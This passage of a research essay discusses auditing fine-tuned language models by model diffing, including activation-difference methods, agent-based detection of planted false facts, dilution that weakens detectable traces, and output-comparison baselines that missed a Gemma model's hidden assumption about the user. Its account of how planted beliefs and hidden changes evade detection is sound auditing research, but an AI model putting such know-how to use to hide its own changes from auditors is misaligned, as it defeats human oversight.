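Spike-ins don't resemble every gene. *Biological controls for standardization and interpretation of adaptive immune receptor repertoire profiling* notes that they cover only a limited range of lengths and chemical compositions. This problem may be more serious for model organisms.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* studied 33 organisms of the same four kinds that Kassem and colleagues used. Its method needs no dictionary. The researchers ran each model, before and after the narrow tuning, on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then inserted this average into a short prompt to see which words the model predicted. For a model trained on false baking facts, the words included "Culinary", even though the web texts were unrelated to baking.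 Steering with the average difference produced text much like the fine-tuning data.

The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send the models five prompts. It identified at least the general topic of the tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

A likely cause of the bias is that every document in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. Replacing the biased part of the activation with the base model's version made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data. On ordinary text, it improved predictions for Qwen and Llama, as expected from overfitting. It made them slightly worse for Gemma 3 1B, which would look like evidence against this explanation, but the control directions had a similar effect, so this result is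 only weak evidence about the bias.

Chat-style tuning left few or no such traces, so success on narrow organisms is weak evidence that a method can find what chat-tuning changed. Failure on them is more informative. If an average over five tokens usually reveals the topic, a BatchTopK crosscoder that misses both false-fact organisms is missing a change that simpler tools can find.

These organisms are becoming a standard benchmark. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) tests an output-based method on 20 of the false-fact models, with the same settings for each. Fixing the settings in advance is good practice, but researchers who develop their methods on one set of unusually easy cases may learn mainly how to solve those cases.

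Diluting the tuning data makes the cases harder. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added unrelated web text. Adding only 4,000 unrelated documents weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. Some models, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false fact less well, so a weaker trace sometimes reflected weaker learning.

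A series of such mixtures would work like the graded ratios of the spike-ins. To copy the biologists more closely, a researcher could plant the false facts in the chat-tuning data itself, at several strengths, and then compare the base and chat models as usual. Suppose the researcher planted 20 facts at each of three strengths and the method found 19, 11 and 2 of them. An auditor would then know roughly how strong a change has to be before its absence from the list is good evidence that it didn't occur. False facts left out of the training data could serve as the unchanged group.

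### Asking a language model to compare the answers

An auditor also needs to know whether looking inside the models finds anything that reading their answers would not. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' outputs. Both start from two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, the researchers group similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group. In the second, the researchers run the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and look for latents that are active more often on one model's answers. This autoencoder never sees the activations of the two models being compared, so the study doesn't test crosscoders.

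The autoencoder and the direct comparison did about equally well when a language model judged their findings on 500 new prompts. Both found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This finding applied to only 17 of the new prompts (3.4%) and was correct on all 17. Only the direct comparison found that the tuned model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The autoencoder tended to give narrower descriptions. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it reported more vertical bars and hyphens where the direct comparison reported more tables.

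The evaluation covers only the differences that a method reports, so on real models it can't count those that both methods missed. A model organism can reveal such a miss because its planted change is known. Kempf and colleagues included a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is female, and neither method found the assumption. Both instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The researchers checked and found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts.

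For changes that show up in ordinary answers, comparing the outputs takes less work than training a crosscoder and leaves much less to interpret. The reason to look at activations is to find changes that ordinary answers don't show, such as the hidden assumption. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, and running a crosscoder on the same Gemma model would be a fair test.
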